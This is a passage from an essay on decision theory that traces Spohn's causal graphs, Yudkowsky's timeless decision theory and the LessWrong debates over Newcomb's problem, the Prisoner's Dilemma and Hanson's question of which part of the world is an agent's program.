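Spohn also wants to recover a recommendation about the act itself, so he removes the decision situation from the graph. The act and the prediction are still correlated, and he represents this correlation by a "shadow arrow" from the act back to the earlier prediction. The arrow stands for a common cause that the smaller graph leaves out, and does not imply backward causation.

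The direction of the arrow between the act and the prediction matters because an intervention on the act cuts any arrow that points into it. If the arrow followed the order of time and ran from the prediction to the act, the correlation would disappear and two-boxing would again be the better choice. Spohn defends his rule by imagining a side effect of the decision that comes after the act. The arrow from the act to that side effect would survive the intervention. An earlier side effect has the same causal relation to the decision, so he sees no reason to treat it differently.

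Ellery Eells, of the "tickle defence", had also put the agent's decision into the graph. In his version, an unknown further factor causes both the decision and the prediction, and the agent still takes both boxes. Spohn drops this factor and has the decision situation cause the prediction.

Spohn explains the difference with smokers. If a gene causes both a smoker's desire to smoke and lung cancer, the smoker is in the gum-chewer's position and may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking, Spohn says a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles this second case. His graphs can therefore distinguish Newcomb's problem from the gum-chewer's problem, which a graph whose choice node is the act cannot do. He has not simply adopted EDT, because he still tells the person with the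 gene to smoke.

The smoker example also shows why the new node is awkward. People usually can't acquire or lose a desire just because doing so would benefit them. In Spohn's formal model, the agent is certain which decision situation she is in, and Spohn has to remove that certainty before he can calculate the value of her options.

### Standing before the boxes

Spohn finds his case easier to make with Kavka's toxin puzzle. In his version, a brain scan at midnight checks whether you intend to drink the toxin at noon the next day. If you decide before midnight to drink it, your decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, and the $10,000 reward outweighs a few hours of sickness.

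On his account, being decided includes intending not to reopen the question. He grants that people sometimes decide twice about the same act, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later just as sincerely refuses. But his graphs show the situation as the agent sees it, and an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided.

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks the agent to decide early. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent may not hear of the game until she is standing in front of the boxes. By then the state that the Predictor detected is in the past, and an objector will say that she can no longer bring it about.

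Spohn answers that she may begin to deliberate at the boxes without beginning to decide there. She was committed to one box all along, "simply by being rational", and she discovers the commitment by deliberating. The Predictor presumably inferred it from her consistently rational conduct. Spohn compares the commitment to the belief that there are no ice bears in Africa, which people hold for years without considering the question. He admits that it sounds strange to be decided about something one has never thought about, and says that this may be the weak part of his account.

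This weakness is serious. If she deliberates and discovers that she was committed to taking both boxes, Spohn can tell her that she was irrational, but the closed box is almost certainly empty and she can do nothing about it. If she discovers that she was committed to taking one box, the million is almost certainly there, and she would get $1,000 more by breaking the commitment. Spohn says that she should not reconsider. But if she does, and treats this as a new decision, his own method puts the new decision node after the prediction and recommends taking both boxes.

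In the discussion under *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, one commenter argues that a past commitment is only a suggestion to one's later self, who still has to decide whether to follow it. Others reply that they often carry out a plan because they settled on it earlier, and that it is easy to write a program that looks for a stored decision before computing a new one. Their examples show that an earlier decision can cause a later act, but the objector asked whether someone who reconsiders the commitment has any reason to keep it. The program doesn't answer that question because it never reconsiders a stored decision.

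Spohn's advice is sound under every version of CDT for an agent who has not yet formed the commitment. Forming it amounts to signing the lawyer's contract the day before the game, except that a state of mind replaces the signature.

### A copy that no cause reaches

The decision situation matters in Newcomb's problem because it has effects other than the act, and the Predictor can observe them. Spohn writes that his whole argument "stands and falls" with the possibility of such side effects. He finds them throughout ordinary life, since people reveal their intentions through gestures and expressions as well as actions.

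Suppose someone builds two exact copies of a person from one template and sends them to different planets, where they play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. No signal passes between them, so nothing that happens in one copy's head affects the other. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the template to each copy's decision situation, and another from each decision situation to that copy's act.

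An intervention on the first copy's decision situation cuts the arrow from the template and does not affect the second copy. Both copies should therefore defect, as in the ordinary game. The graph has the same form as Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem, with the template in place of his unknown factor.

Going further back does not help. A change to the template would change both players, but the builder designed the template, and neither player can affect it now.

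Elsewhere, Spohn has defended cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by supposing that the two players' decision situations causally influence each other. He accepts that without that influence, both players should defect. The copies on different planets have no such influence on each other.

A comment quoted in *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* credits Spohn with discovering the procedure of timeless decision theory before Yudkowsky, because both theories add a node for the agent's decision process and intervene on it. The two theories give the same advice in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree about the copies because Spohn's node is a state of one person's mind, so the second copy has its own node. Hofstadter's schoolchildren also had separate minds and no contact, but they had the same answer to 507 divided by 13.

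## 2009 to 2010: the decision as the output of a computation

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposed a causal graph in which the two copies on different planets still act alike after an intervention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about artificial intelligence, stated the theory in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That output includes whatever any other copy or simulation of the computation produces. He published a longer paper in 2010.

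Timeless decision theory (TDT) combines two claims. The first, about prediction, is that causal graphs need nodes for the results of abstract computations. The second, about choice, is that an agent comparing her options should intervene on the node for her own computation. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, so each needs its own argument.

### Two calculators and one product

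The argument for the new nodes starts from the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. Someone has keyed 678 × 987 into both and is about to press equals. You haven't done the multiplication and know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, which you think are equally likely.

You can inspect the machines as closely as you like before they run, including their keys, batteries and circuits. You will still not know the digits unless you work through the multiplication yourself, but you will be sure that the two displays will match.

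A graph of the physical causes looks like this:

Factory → Calculator in Mongolia → Display in Mongolia

Factory → Calculator on Neptune → Display on Neptune

Such graphs satisfy the Markov condition, which means that once you know a variable's direct causes, you can learn more about it only from its effects. You have inspected both calculators, and they are the only direct causes of the displays. The condition therefore implies that you should treat the displays in Mongolia and on Neptune as independent, like two tosses of a coin.

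| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Physical causes only | With a node for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669,186 | 669,168 | 25% | 0 |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | 25% | 0 |
| 669,168 | 669,168 | 25% | 50% |

The physical graph gives a mismatch a probability of one half, but nobody who had inspected the machines would bet on a mismatch at even odds. Yudkowsky repairs the graph by adding a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each display. You are unsure of the product, and both displays depend on it, so your uncertainty about one display is correlated with your uncertainty about the other.

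The 2009 post imagines calculators on Mars and Venus that both multiply 123 by 456, and contrasts them with a pair of envelopes. If someone on Earth seals matching cards in two envelopes and sends one to each planet, opening one tells you what is in the other, unless you watched the cards go in and already know. Even if you watched everything go into the calculators, seeing the first display still tells you what the second shows, because you didn't already know the product. Yudkowsky calls this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty.

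Evidence also travels through the new node as it would through an ordinary cause. In the post, two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086. Suppose those are the only two candidates, equally likely at the start, and each calculator has an independent 1 percent chance of showing the wrong one. The third reading cancels one of the other two, and the remaining reading makes 56,088 99 percent likely. The same reasoning applies to three thermometers in one room, where the temperature is a physical cause of all three readings.

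But a product is not a physical cause, and a reasoner with enough time would not need a node for it. She could multiply the numbers, or follow the electrons through the circuits, and be certain of both displays. The node stands for a calculation she has not done. That is a good reason to include it in a graph used for prediction, since everyone who makes predictions has limited time, but it is less obvious that an unfinished calculation is something she could choose to set.

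### Andy at seven and at eight

Yudkowsky then replaces the calculators with a man called Andy. At 7AM the Predictor scans Andy's brain. It runs a simulation from the scan to find out what he will do when he faces the boxes, and fills or does not fill the closed box accordingly. Andy chooses at 8AM. The physical graph has the same shape as before:

Andy at 7AM → Simulation → Closed box

Andy at 7AM → Andy at 8AM → Andy's choice

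An onlooker with a complete printout of the scan but no means to run it might think Andy equally likely to take one box or two. The simulation's result and Andy's choice at 8AM both descend from his state at 7AM. Since she knows that state, the Markov condition makes the two independent. She should then give a probability of one quarter to Andy's taking both boxes and finding the million, which is absurd if the simulation is faithful. To avoid this, she needs to add a node to her causal graph for the output of Andy's computation, with one arrow to the simulation's result and another to what Andy does at 8AM.

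The node represents both runs of the computation only while their inputs are the same. If a friend phones Andy at half past seven with an argument he has never heard, he and the simulation no longer carry out the same computation. A Predictor using this method must therefore simulate everything that will affect Andy's choice.

Spohn's extra node is a state of mind at a particular time. If Andy first hears of the game at 8AM, the state the Predictor scanned is already an hour old. The output of Andy's computation is not tied to a time, so the question of whether he is too late to settle it does not arise in the same form.

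### The rule

The decision rule changes one clause of Gibbard and Harper's formula. They asked what would happen if the agent were to do A. In TDT the agent asks what would happen if her computation were to output A:

T(A) = Σ P(if this computation were to output A, O would obtain) × D(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, D(O) is the desirability of each, and the probabilities take account of everything else the agent knows. She chooses the A with the highest total.

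To apply the rule, she first draws a causal graph that includes nodes for the computations whose results she doesn't know. She then fixes what she knows about her own computation's starting state, including its inputs. This makes the earlier factors that gave her those inputs irrelevant, an effect known as screening off. Finally, she intervenes on the output node, setting it to each option in turn and recalculating everything that depends on it.

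"This computation" refers to the calculation that is evaluating the formula, which could lead to a regress. If the agent had to find out what her computation outputs before she could evaluate her options, she would have to run it, and that run would contain another run. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* borrows a device from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to write formulas that refer to themselves. The agent supposes each possible output by intervention, compares the results, and gives the output with the best result, without ever predicting her own output.

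In Newcomb's problem with a faithful simulation, setting the node to "one box" makes the simulation take one box too, so the closed box is full and Andy gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "two boxes" leaves the closed box empty, and he gets $1,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the probability p that the box is full was the same for both choices. Here p is 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing because the intervention is further up the graph. The act itself still has no effect on the box.

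### A gene that shapes the chooser

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends taking one box, so Yudkowsky needed a case to separate it from TDT. He used a version of the gum example in which a gene called CGTA gives people a taste for gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum protects slightly against the abscesses.

| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
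| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

If 90 percent of chewers and 10 percent of abstainers have the gene, then about 81 percent of chewers and 20 percent of abstainers die of abscesses. Someone applying EDT to these figures alone would avoid chewing, even though it would lower their risk.

The gene affects the agent's tastes, which are among the inputs to her computation. She takes these inputs as given before she compares her options. Her craving may well raise her probability of having the gene, but by the same amount whether she chews or not. No arrow runs from the output of her computation to her genes, so setting the output to "chew" doesn't change the gene's probability. Chewing lowers her risk by ten percentage points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't, so TDT recommends chewing, as CDT does.

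The gene helps determine which computation she runs, whereas the simulation in Newcomb's problem runs the same computation she does and so produces the same result. TDT's graph represents this difference, so TDT can give the same answer as CDT about the gum but a different one about the boxes.

### Prisoners who may or may not be copies

The discussion below the 2009 post uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players are exact copies with the same inputs, one output node has arrows to both acts. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives each player 5 and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so both cooperate.

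In his version with Newcomb's boxes, Lewis called taking the thousand "ratting" because he considered it rational, though he admitted this was controversial. Under TDT, his prisoners do not rat if they are copies of each other, because each gets a million if their shared computation outputs "leave it" and only a thousand if it outputs "take it".

Hofstadter had already reached this verdict for exact copies, under the name of superrationality. Under TDT, the agent defects if the other player will defect whatever her computation outputs, because defecting gets her 1 and cooperating gets her 0. She also defects against someone who will cooperate regardless, because defecting then gets her 6 and cooperating gets her 5.

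Now suppose she doesn't know which opponent she has drawn. A fraction f of the possible opponents run her computation, and the rest choose independently of it. Defecting gains her 1 against any of the rest but loses her 4 against a copy, because the copy defects too. She should therefore cooperate when 4f is greater than 1 − f, or when f is more than one fifth, however many of the others cooperate.

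Yudkowsky noticed the awkward consequence that belonging to a small group of like-minded agents can be an advantage, because its members can defect without many others also defecting. He argued that agents in a large group could not gain this advantage by basing their choice on a coin or some private oddity, because the other members would have the same clear motive to do so and would reach the same decision, "with predictable results". He described his grasp of these questions as still shaky.

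Another participant in the discussion used the same arithmetic to argue against the theory. In this person's example, an organiser has built some AI players that run TDT and cannot be altered. You may submit one more player, and the organiser's players can read its program. Each of the organiser's players thinks it is as likely to meet yours as another of the organiser's.

If you submit a player that runs TDT, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. If you submit one that runs CDT, each of the organiser's players calculates that cooperating is worth 2.5, because half of its opponents will cooperate and half will defect, and that defecting is worth 1, because all its opponents will then defect. The organiser's players therefore cooperate, while your CDT player defects and gets 6, so you should submit CDT whichever theory you follow yourself.

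One of Yudkowsky's arguments for TDT is that it is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who follows it would not want to replace it. A causal decision theorist who could rewrite her own program would change it so that she takes one box, for the same reason that she would sign the lawyer's contract the day before the game. The post calls the result "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT", partly because rewriting herself today can affect only future forecasts. If a Predictor scanned her last week, her new program would still have her take both boxes.

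Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which an agent's payoff depends on what she decides and not on how she decides it. The submission game is not such a problem, because the organiser's players react to how your player's choice is connected to theirs. He also wondered, but left open, whether those players could do better by defecting whenever you submit a CDT player, which would remove your reason for submitting one. The answer is fair, but it narrows the claim. Among agents who can read one another's programs, the procedure often affects the payoff, and the argument from reflective consistency doesn't show that TDT is best in those cases.

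### Where to intervene

The calculators are a reason to include the output node in the graph, and the verdicts follow from intervening on that node. But a causal theorist can draw the same graph, with the abstract output above both Andy's choice and the simulation, and intervene on the choice instead. This removes the arrow into the choice and leaves the simulation unaffected, so Andy takes both boxes. Yudkowsky therefore needs to show that the choice is the wrong place to intervene, and he has several arguments.

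A causal decision theorist describes herself with a different graph from the one she uses for everybody else. When she watches other contestants, she sees them as physical systems whose choices are correlated with the contents of the closed box, so if one of them takes both boxes, she concludes that the closed box is empty. In the graph she uses for her own turn, her choice has no connection to the box's contents. Yet she is the same kind of physical system as the other contestants, and the Predictor treated her in the same way.

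She can answer that she uses one graph for two purposes. She observes the other contestants and intervenes on her own act. If she asked what would happen if someone forced another contestant to take both boxes, she would cut the arrow into his act just as she cuts the arrow into hers. I think this answers the charge of inconsistency. It doesn't explain why deciding should resemble forcing, and the remaining arguments depend on that.

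Yudkowsky next objects to the world the agent imagines when she intervenes. Suppose the simulation took one box, so the million is there, and she considers taking both. She knows that the simulation and her own deliberation carry out the same computation, yet in the world she imagines, that computation outputs "one box" in the machine and "two boxes" in her head. This is like planning for the possibility that the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune could correctly give different answers to the same multiplication.

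A causal theorist will say that she imagines nothing so strange. Her computation could output "one box" while some outside force made her arm take both boxes, much as a cosmic ray can make a working calculator show the wrong digits. That world is possible, but her reasoning does not control her arm in it, and she is using it to decide what her reasoning should conclude.

She has a respectable precedent for doing so. When I say that a match would have lit had I struck it, I imagine the same past, then a small interruption in the normal course of events that brings my hand down. I don't usually trace what else would have had to differ for me to strike it. Causal theorists apply the same method to choices. It causes no trouble with the match because nothing else depends on why I struck it, but the contents of the closed box depend on the reasoning that leads to the choice.

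TDT has its own difficulty, as Yudkowsky admits. If Andy's computation has only one output, at least one of the worlds he considers is logically impossible. If it in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and the 2010 paper gives no general account of them. Yudkowsky's defence is that Andy doesn't yet know which of the two worlds is impossible, whereas the causal decision theorist, who imagines one computation with two outputs, knows from the start that her world is. This is a real difference, since mathematicians also explore assumptions that may turn out to be contradictory and stop when they find the contradiction. But the defence makes the rule depend on the agent's ignorance of her own output, so an agent who proved in advance what she would do could no longer rely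 on it.

### The side bet

Yudkowsky also tries to show that the causal decision theorist's probabilities will cost her money. Suppose that the closed box was full in 63 of the last 100 games. She is about to take both boxes, and because her graph makes the contents independent of her act, she gives the box a 63 percent chance of being full. Someone offers her a bet that costs $100 and returns $500 if it is. She calculates

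0.63 × $500 − $100 = +$215

and accepts. But the Predictor foresaw that she would take both, so the box is empty. She loses the $100, and will lose it again nearly every time she plays.

The figure of 63 percent would be correct if an outside force, rather than her own reasoning, pressed the button for "two boxes". Her taking both would then give her no evidence about the forecast. Over many such games the box would be full 63 percent of the time, and the bet would pay. Yudkowsky objects that her own computation presses the button and that the simulation ran that computation too, so the 63 percent doesn't apply to her game.

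However, a careful causal theorist need not accept the bet. The bet is worth taking only if the box has more than a 20 percent chance of being full. If the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, she should accept only if she thinks, before choosing, that there is at least a 19 percent chance she will take only the closed box. If she knows that she follows CDT, she should put that chance close to zero. The box then has about a 1 percent chance of being full, the bet is worth about −$95, and she declines it. She still takes both boxes, because CDT recommends this for every value of p.

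So the bet works only against an agent who relies on the record of past games and ignores what she knows about herself. A more careful agent makes her error about the option she rejects. She gives the closed box a 1 percent chance of being full and uses that figure to value both taking one box and taking two. As a prediction about people who take one box, it is 98 percentage points too low. She never loses money on this error because she never takes one box. She also doesn't regard it as an error, because she doesn't intend the figure to predict what she would find if her reasoning led her to take one box. Yudkowsky thinks an agent needs that prediction when weighing an option.

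### Changing and determining

The usual objection to taking one box is that nobody can change the past. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change the future either. If Andy picks up a box at 8AM, then that was already the only future at 7:59, and his deliberation determined it without changing it. In TDT, the output of Andy's computation determines the contents of the closed box in the same way. The contents don't change at 8AM, and the theory is timeless in the sense that it doesn't require them to.

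He uses the same idea to answer those who think that determinism makes choice an illusion. If physics determines what Andy will do, it does so through Andy's weighing of the options, and if the weighing had come out differently, he would have acted differently. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he goes further and says that "effective choice requires determinism", because Andy's reasoning would have less control over his arm if the arm's movements did not reliably follow from it. He also says that upbringing and education determine which person faces the decision, but that what the person then decides is up to that person. The decision rule makes the same division, since the agent takes the starting state of her computation as given and intervenes only on its output.

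Hofstadter's schoolgirl could object that the answer to 507 divided by 13 is also fixed, and that it isn't up to her. TDT has a good reply. Long division takes no account of what would follow from its answer, so the answer would be 39 even if it harmed the whole class. Andy's computation reaches its output by comparing what would follow from each option. If one-boxers got nothing and two-boxers got the million, the inputs would change, making it a different computation with a different output. This gives some meaning to the claim that the output is up to him, even though it is as fixed as the result of any arithmetic.

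Yudkowsky's point about change doesn't remove every difference between the closed box and Andy's arm. A chain of physical events leads from Andy's deliberation to the movement of his arm, but none leads to the closed box. Causal theorists hold that only such a chain counts as control. Yudkowsky's point shows that the direction of time alone can't be their reason for denying that Andy controls the box. They can still appeal to the chain itself, as they must anyway when two copies choose at the same moment.

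### Predictors who are not exact simulators

All these results assume that the Predictor runs Andy's own computation. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, we know only that the Predictor is usually right, and Yudkowsky calls his way of handling imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc". The easiest case is a faithful simulation on an unreliable machine, where the arrow from the output node to the forecast works only some of the time, like the arrow to a calculator that cosmic rays sometimes strike. If it works 99 percent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, the same figures as under EDT and on Spohn's graph.

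A TDT agent should consider how a Predictor makes its forecasts as well as how often they are right. Suppose two Predictors are each right 60 percent of the time. One simulates the agent on a machine that reports the wrong choice four times in ten. Setting her output to "one box" is worth $600,000 and setting it to "two boxes" is worth $401,000, so she should take one box. The other Predictor gives her a questionnaire about her age and schooling, looks up how similar people have chosen, and never models her reasoning. Those facts are related to the forecast as the gene is to the abscesses. No arrow runs from her output to the forecast, so she should take both boxes. EDT, using only the 60 percent accuracy, recommends one box in both cases, and CDT recommends two boxes in both.

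Real predictors mostly fall between these. An old friend may foresee what Andy will do by following a rough version of his argument, skipping some steps and guessing others. It is hard to say whether she has carried out his computation inaccurately or a different computation that tends to agree with it, and the strength of the arrow depends on the answer. The 2009 post lists this problem among the theory's "visible incompletenesses". It gives no full method for drawing graphs in which computations are only loosely correlated, or in which one reasons about another without simulating it. Yudkowsky still thought TDT was an improvement on CDT, and complained that CDT's counterfactuals arrive as "mana from heaven".

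The meaning of "the same computation" is clear for exact copies, but in other cases one must decide how much of a person belongs to the computation before drawing any arrows from it. Within two months of the post, the economist Robin Hanson asked which program a person is.

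## 2009 to 2012: which part of the world is the agent's program?

In September 2009, a month before Hanson raised his question, Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* worked out what follows from each of three candidates for the choice node: the agent's action, the agent's "innards" (her physical circuitry) and the output of the agent's algorithm. Two cases distinguish the candidates. In one, a Predictor scans the agent's brain before filling the boxes. In the other, the agent plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent who has no causal link with her.

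| Choice node | Predictor who scans her brain | Similar agent with no causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Her action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Her innards | Takes one box | Defects |
| Her algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates if the other agent probably runs the same algorithm |

One graph is enough to produce all these verdicts. A reader asked Salamon what it would look like with the innards and the algorithm both drawn in, and someone answered that an arrow would run from the algorithm to the innards and another from the innards to the action. Adding the scan and the other agent gives:

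Algorithm's output → Her innards → Her action

Her innards → Brain scan → Closed box

Algorithm's output → Other agent's innards → Other agent's action

An intervention on her action changes neither the box nor the other agent. An intervention on her innards changes the scan, and so the box, but it cuts the arrow from the algorithm and does not change the other agent. Only an intervention on the algorithm's output changes both. A reply in the discussion gives the general rule that the agent has to treat her choice node as uncorrelated with everything except its effects. Choosing the innards node therefore leads to defection for the same reason that Spohn's decision situation does.

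### The date of the innards

If the agent's program is identified with her innards, we must also specify the time at which we mean them. One reader imagined a Predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on the contestant's forehead and never studies her reasoning. People with red dots have a mental dysfunction that makes them answer "one box!" to every question. People with blue dots have working brains, and all of them so far have taken both boxes. The Predictor fills the box only for people with red dots, and has never been wrong. The reader thought a contestant with a blue dot should take both boxes under every theory in the discussion, because nothing she decides can change her dot.

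A reply disputed this. An agent who intervenes on her innards asks what would have followed if she had been built differently, and the answer depends on when the difference begins. If she imagines different circuitry as of this morning, the Predictor's rule about dots stays the same, and she should take both boxes. But if the Predictor learned the rule by watching earlier contestants, some of them built to her design, she could imagine that the design was different before those games. Then people with blue dots would have taken one box, the Predictor would have learned a different rule, and her box might now be full. Fisher's disposition-based theory had the same problem with its "critical point".

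An algorithm's output has no date, but according to the reply, a similar dependence arises for it too. The agent has to know whether the Predictor arrived at its rule by studying "things like me", so she has to know who else runs her algorithm.

### Running the wrong algorithm by accident

Another participant worried that an agent might be wrong about which algorithm she runs, for instance because a cosmic ray made her hardware compute something else. The graph above has an arrow from the algorithm to the innards, which implies that the algorithm determines what the circuits do. The participant wanted to reverse the arrow, so that the state of the hardware determines which of all possible algorithms she runs, and that algorithm produces the output.

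Someone else pointed out that intervening on the selected algorithm would cut the arrows into it, and with them its connection to the Predictor's forecast. The participant concluded that the agent has to intervene while unsure which node is hers. She would try each candidate in turn and weight each result by the probability that the candidate is hers.

In Newcomb's problem this works well. Suppose that the Predictor ran a certain algorithm, that the agent gives probability s to running the same one, and that otherwise her output has no bearing on the box. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is then

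s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so she should take one box whenever s is above one in a thousand. An agent can cope with a great deal of doubt about which algorithm she runs, as long as there is a right answer for her to be in doubt about.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson denied that any one part of the world is the agent's program. He wrote that any physical object can be described in many ways as a program running on data. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and its data are the arrangement of its particles and fields. At the other extreme, each exact physical state is its own program, with no data. There are an enormous number of ways to divide program from data between these extremes.

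Under TDT, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of its computation, so what Andy should do depends on which part of the world counts as his program. If it is the laws of physics, he should choose as if he controlled every object in the universe, whereas if it is his exact physical state, he should choose as if he controlled only that state.

The divisions in between cause trouble in more ordinary cases. Suppose Andy plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, against a brother who learned the same principles from the same parents but slept badly last night. The same two brains can be described in two ways. If Andy's program is his principles, and a night's sleep is data that doesn't affect this choice, his brother's move will match his own, so cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 1. If the program includes his whole state of mind, his brother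 runs a different one, and Andy gains 1 by defecting whatever his brother does.

A defender of TDT could avoid the extreme of treating the laws of physics as Andy's algorithm by distinguishing an algorithm from a computation, which is an algorithm run on particular inputs. The laws of physics applied to Andy's atoms are one computation and the same laws applied to a teapot's atoms are another, so Andy doesn't choose for the teapot. But this pushes the defender towards the opposite extreme, because the Predictor's simulation of Andy is also made of different atoms in a different arrangement, and so has different inputs. Andy therefore doesn't choose for the simulation either, and TDT loses its reason for taking one box.

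### One equation and many descriptions

Yudkowsky replied that by "this computation" he meant one equation, TDT's self-referring formula for the best action, and not the whole brain. TDT assumes that the agent decides by evaluating this equation. This gives her a single mathematical fact to be unsure of, namely which action the equation yields.

On this account, the agent supposes that the equation yields a certain action and infers what else would be true, much as she would after reading a calculator. She doesn't need a list of the things that count as the same computation. Yudkowsky imagines someone who knows a calculator's circuit diagram, types in 3 + 3 without knowing the answer, and sees a 6. This person can take the result to mean that 3 + 3 = 6, that circuits of this design light up in this pattern, that 3 + 3 is an even number, or that 2 × 3 = 6. Each interpretation may lead to a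 different conclusion about some other calculator, but since all of them are true, the conclusions can contradict each other only if there is a mistake in the reasoning.

He used a similar argument against the idea that Andy might choose for the laws of physics. While every option still looks physically possible to Andy, he learns nothing new about physics by supposing that he outputs one of them. He could learn something only if he already knew that one of his options was incompatible with the laws, but then he would know that the equation doesn't yield that option and would have stopped considering it.

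Hanson was not satisfied, and asked whether the agent's probabilities and desires were the input to the equation, and whether "that computation" covered every use of TDT or only the places in spacetime where someone considers this input. Yudkowsky said that one could look at it either way, and asked for a case in which it mattered. Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory was a close relative of TDT, offered a Prisoner's Dilemma between players whose programs or data are not quite identical, where it is unclear whether the agent should think of herself as settling both moves or only her own.

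Yudkowsky answered that an onlooker would face the same difficulty. An onlooker who partly knew both players' source code, and learned what one of them would do, would still have to work out what to infer about the other. So the difficulty arises in reasoning about logical facts in general, and a decision theory can leave it to whatever theory eventually explains such reasoning. Dai agreed that a general theory of logical uncertainty would make it unnecessary to answer Hanson's question.

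Nobody had such a theory, and Yudkowsky called the missing part a "magic module". His reply meets Hanson's objection for a machine built to evaluate the equation, since such a machine can describe itself in many ways without getting conflicting advice. But it leaves the question open for Andy and his brother, who at best approximate the equation. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether an agent of that kind should reason about the equation or about her approximation of it.

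Yudkowsky also found that the comparison with calculators fails in one respect. If the agent sees a machine like herself choose option B over option A, she can infer that B has the higher expected value. When she supposes that she will choose B, she must not draw that inference, or each option would look like the best one while she was considering it. Yet she must still infer that her copies will choose B. He had two ideas for allowing the inference about her copies while blocking the one about expected value, but had not settled on either.

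### Taking the division as given

Dai suggested that a decision theory could take the division into program and data as an input. EDT already takes the agent's probabilities and desires as inputs, CDT also takes a set of causal relationships, and TDT would take the division between program and data as well.

His own theory shows why this seemed natural to him. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The physical universe is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI searches that program for the places where S receives X, and chooses the output that makes the whole program run the way the AI prefers. The division between such an agent's program and the rest of the world is clear, because its designers made it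 when they wrote S.

This still leaves part of Hanson's question unanswered. One major open problem Dai lists is how to faithfully translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. Whoever does this has to decide which physical events count as a run of S. One participant also objected that the designers' division is arbitrary, since many programming languages don't distinguish code from data.

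Dai thought that people, too, could usually see an obvious division, even without a formal rule for making it. Hanson replied that it rarely seemed obvious to him, and asked which parts of him were program and which were data. Others tried to answer, and one proposed that the program is whatever you control fully and can hold constant across all the situations in the problem. For a firm trading in a market, that might be everything that determines what the firm does. For an employee caught up in the firm's internal politics, it would be only herself, and for someone worried about procrastination, only a part of her own mind. This proposal fairly describes how people set up problems, but it is circular as an answer to Hanson, because one has to know what one controls before applying it, and TDT is itself a theory about what one controls.

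Another participant suggested a crash dummy test. If someone pushes you off a cliff, a dummy in your place would fall at the same rate, so your falling is not the work of your program. Writing down a plan and carrying it out with your own muscles is the work of your program. The test handles both examples correctly, but most of what happens in a brain lies somewhere between them. A third person refused to draw any line between his program and the rest of the world, because what he sees can change the way he thinks, so even the light entering his eyes is a kind of program.

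Defenders of Dai's suggestion compared the missing division to a prior, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before she has any evidence. Bayesian reasoning is useful even though it doesn't specify which prior to start with. A critic replied that "prior" can serve as a "get out of jail card" for anyone who wants to stop investigating. If game theorists had advised each player to do whatever was best given her prior about her opponent, they would never have discovered Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The two cases also differ because people with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates, while people who divide Andy differently can watch him play a thousand games and still disagree about who else runs his program.

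Hanson accepted that a theory of how people behave might depend on what each person takes herself to be. But he said that a theory of how people ought to choose, if it gives identity a central place, needs to include an account of what they ought to take themselves to be. Someone replied by asking why he didn't demand the same of CDT. A causal decision theorist in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes her options to be cooperating and defecting. She could instead identify with both players and take her options to be the four possible pairs of moves. The only reason she doesn't is that she already knows which acts are hers before she applies the theory.

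The reply is right that CDT also needs an account of this kind. Hedden and Schwarz later ran into the same problem when they tried to say what an agent's options are. But CDT's advice depends less on the answer, because it recommends taking both boxes under either of their accounts. Under TDT, Andy can go from cooperating with his brother to defecting by changing how he divides himself. No rival theory supplied what Hanson asked for either, but that doesn't show that TDT can do without it.

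### Coordinates in place of a program

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent participant in these discussions, thought that an agent could identify her decision without mentioning a program. In another exchange on the forum, someone described the agent as deciding a logical fact, that "the program-that-is-you" produces a certain output, and Nesov replied that one could just as well talk about the physical fact that she decides as she does. Someone could specify the event's spacetime coordinates and then work out what is there. The agent would still have to consider what that event implies about the decisions of her near-copies elsewhere, and she would count this among its ordinary consequences. He granted that abstract structures such as programs are more convenient to work with.

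This separates where a decision is located from what follows from it, two questions that the rest of the debate tends to treat as one. An agent can agree with the causal theorist that her decision is an event in her brain at eight in the morning, and still hold that if it goes one way, an event in someone else's brain goes the same way.

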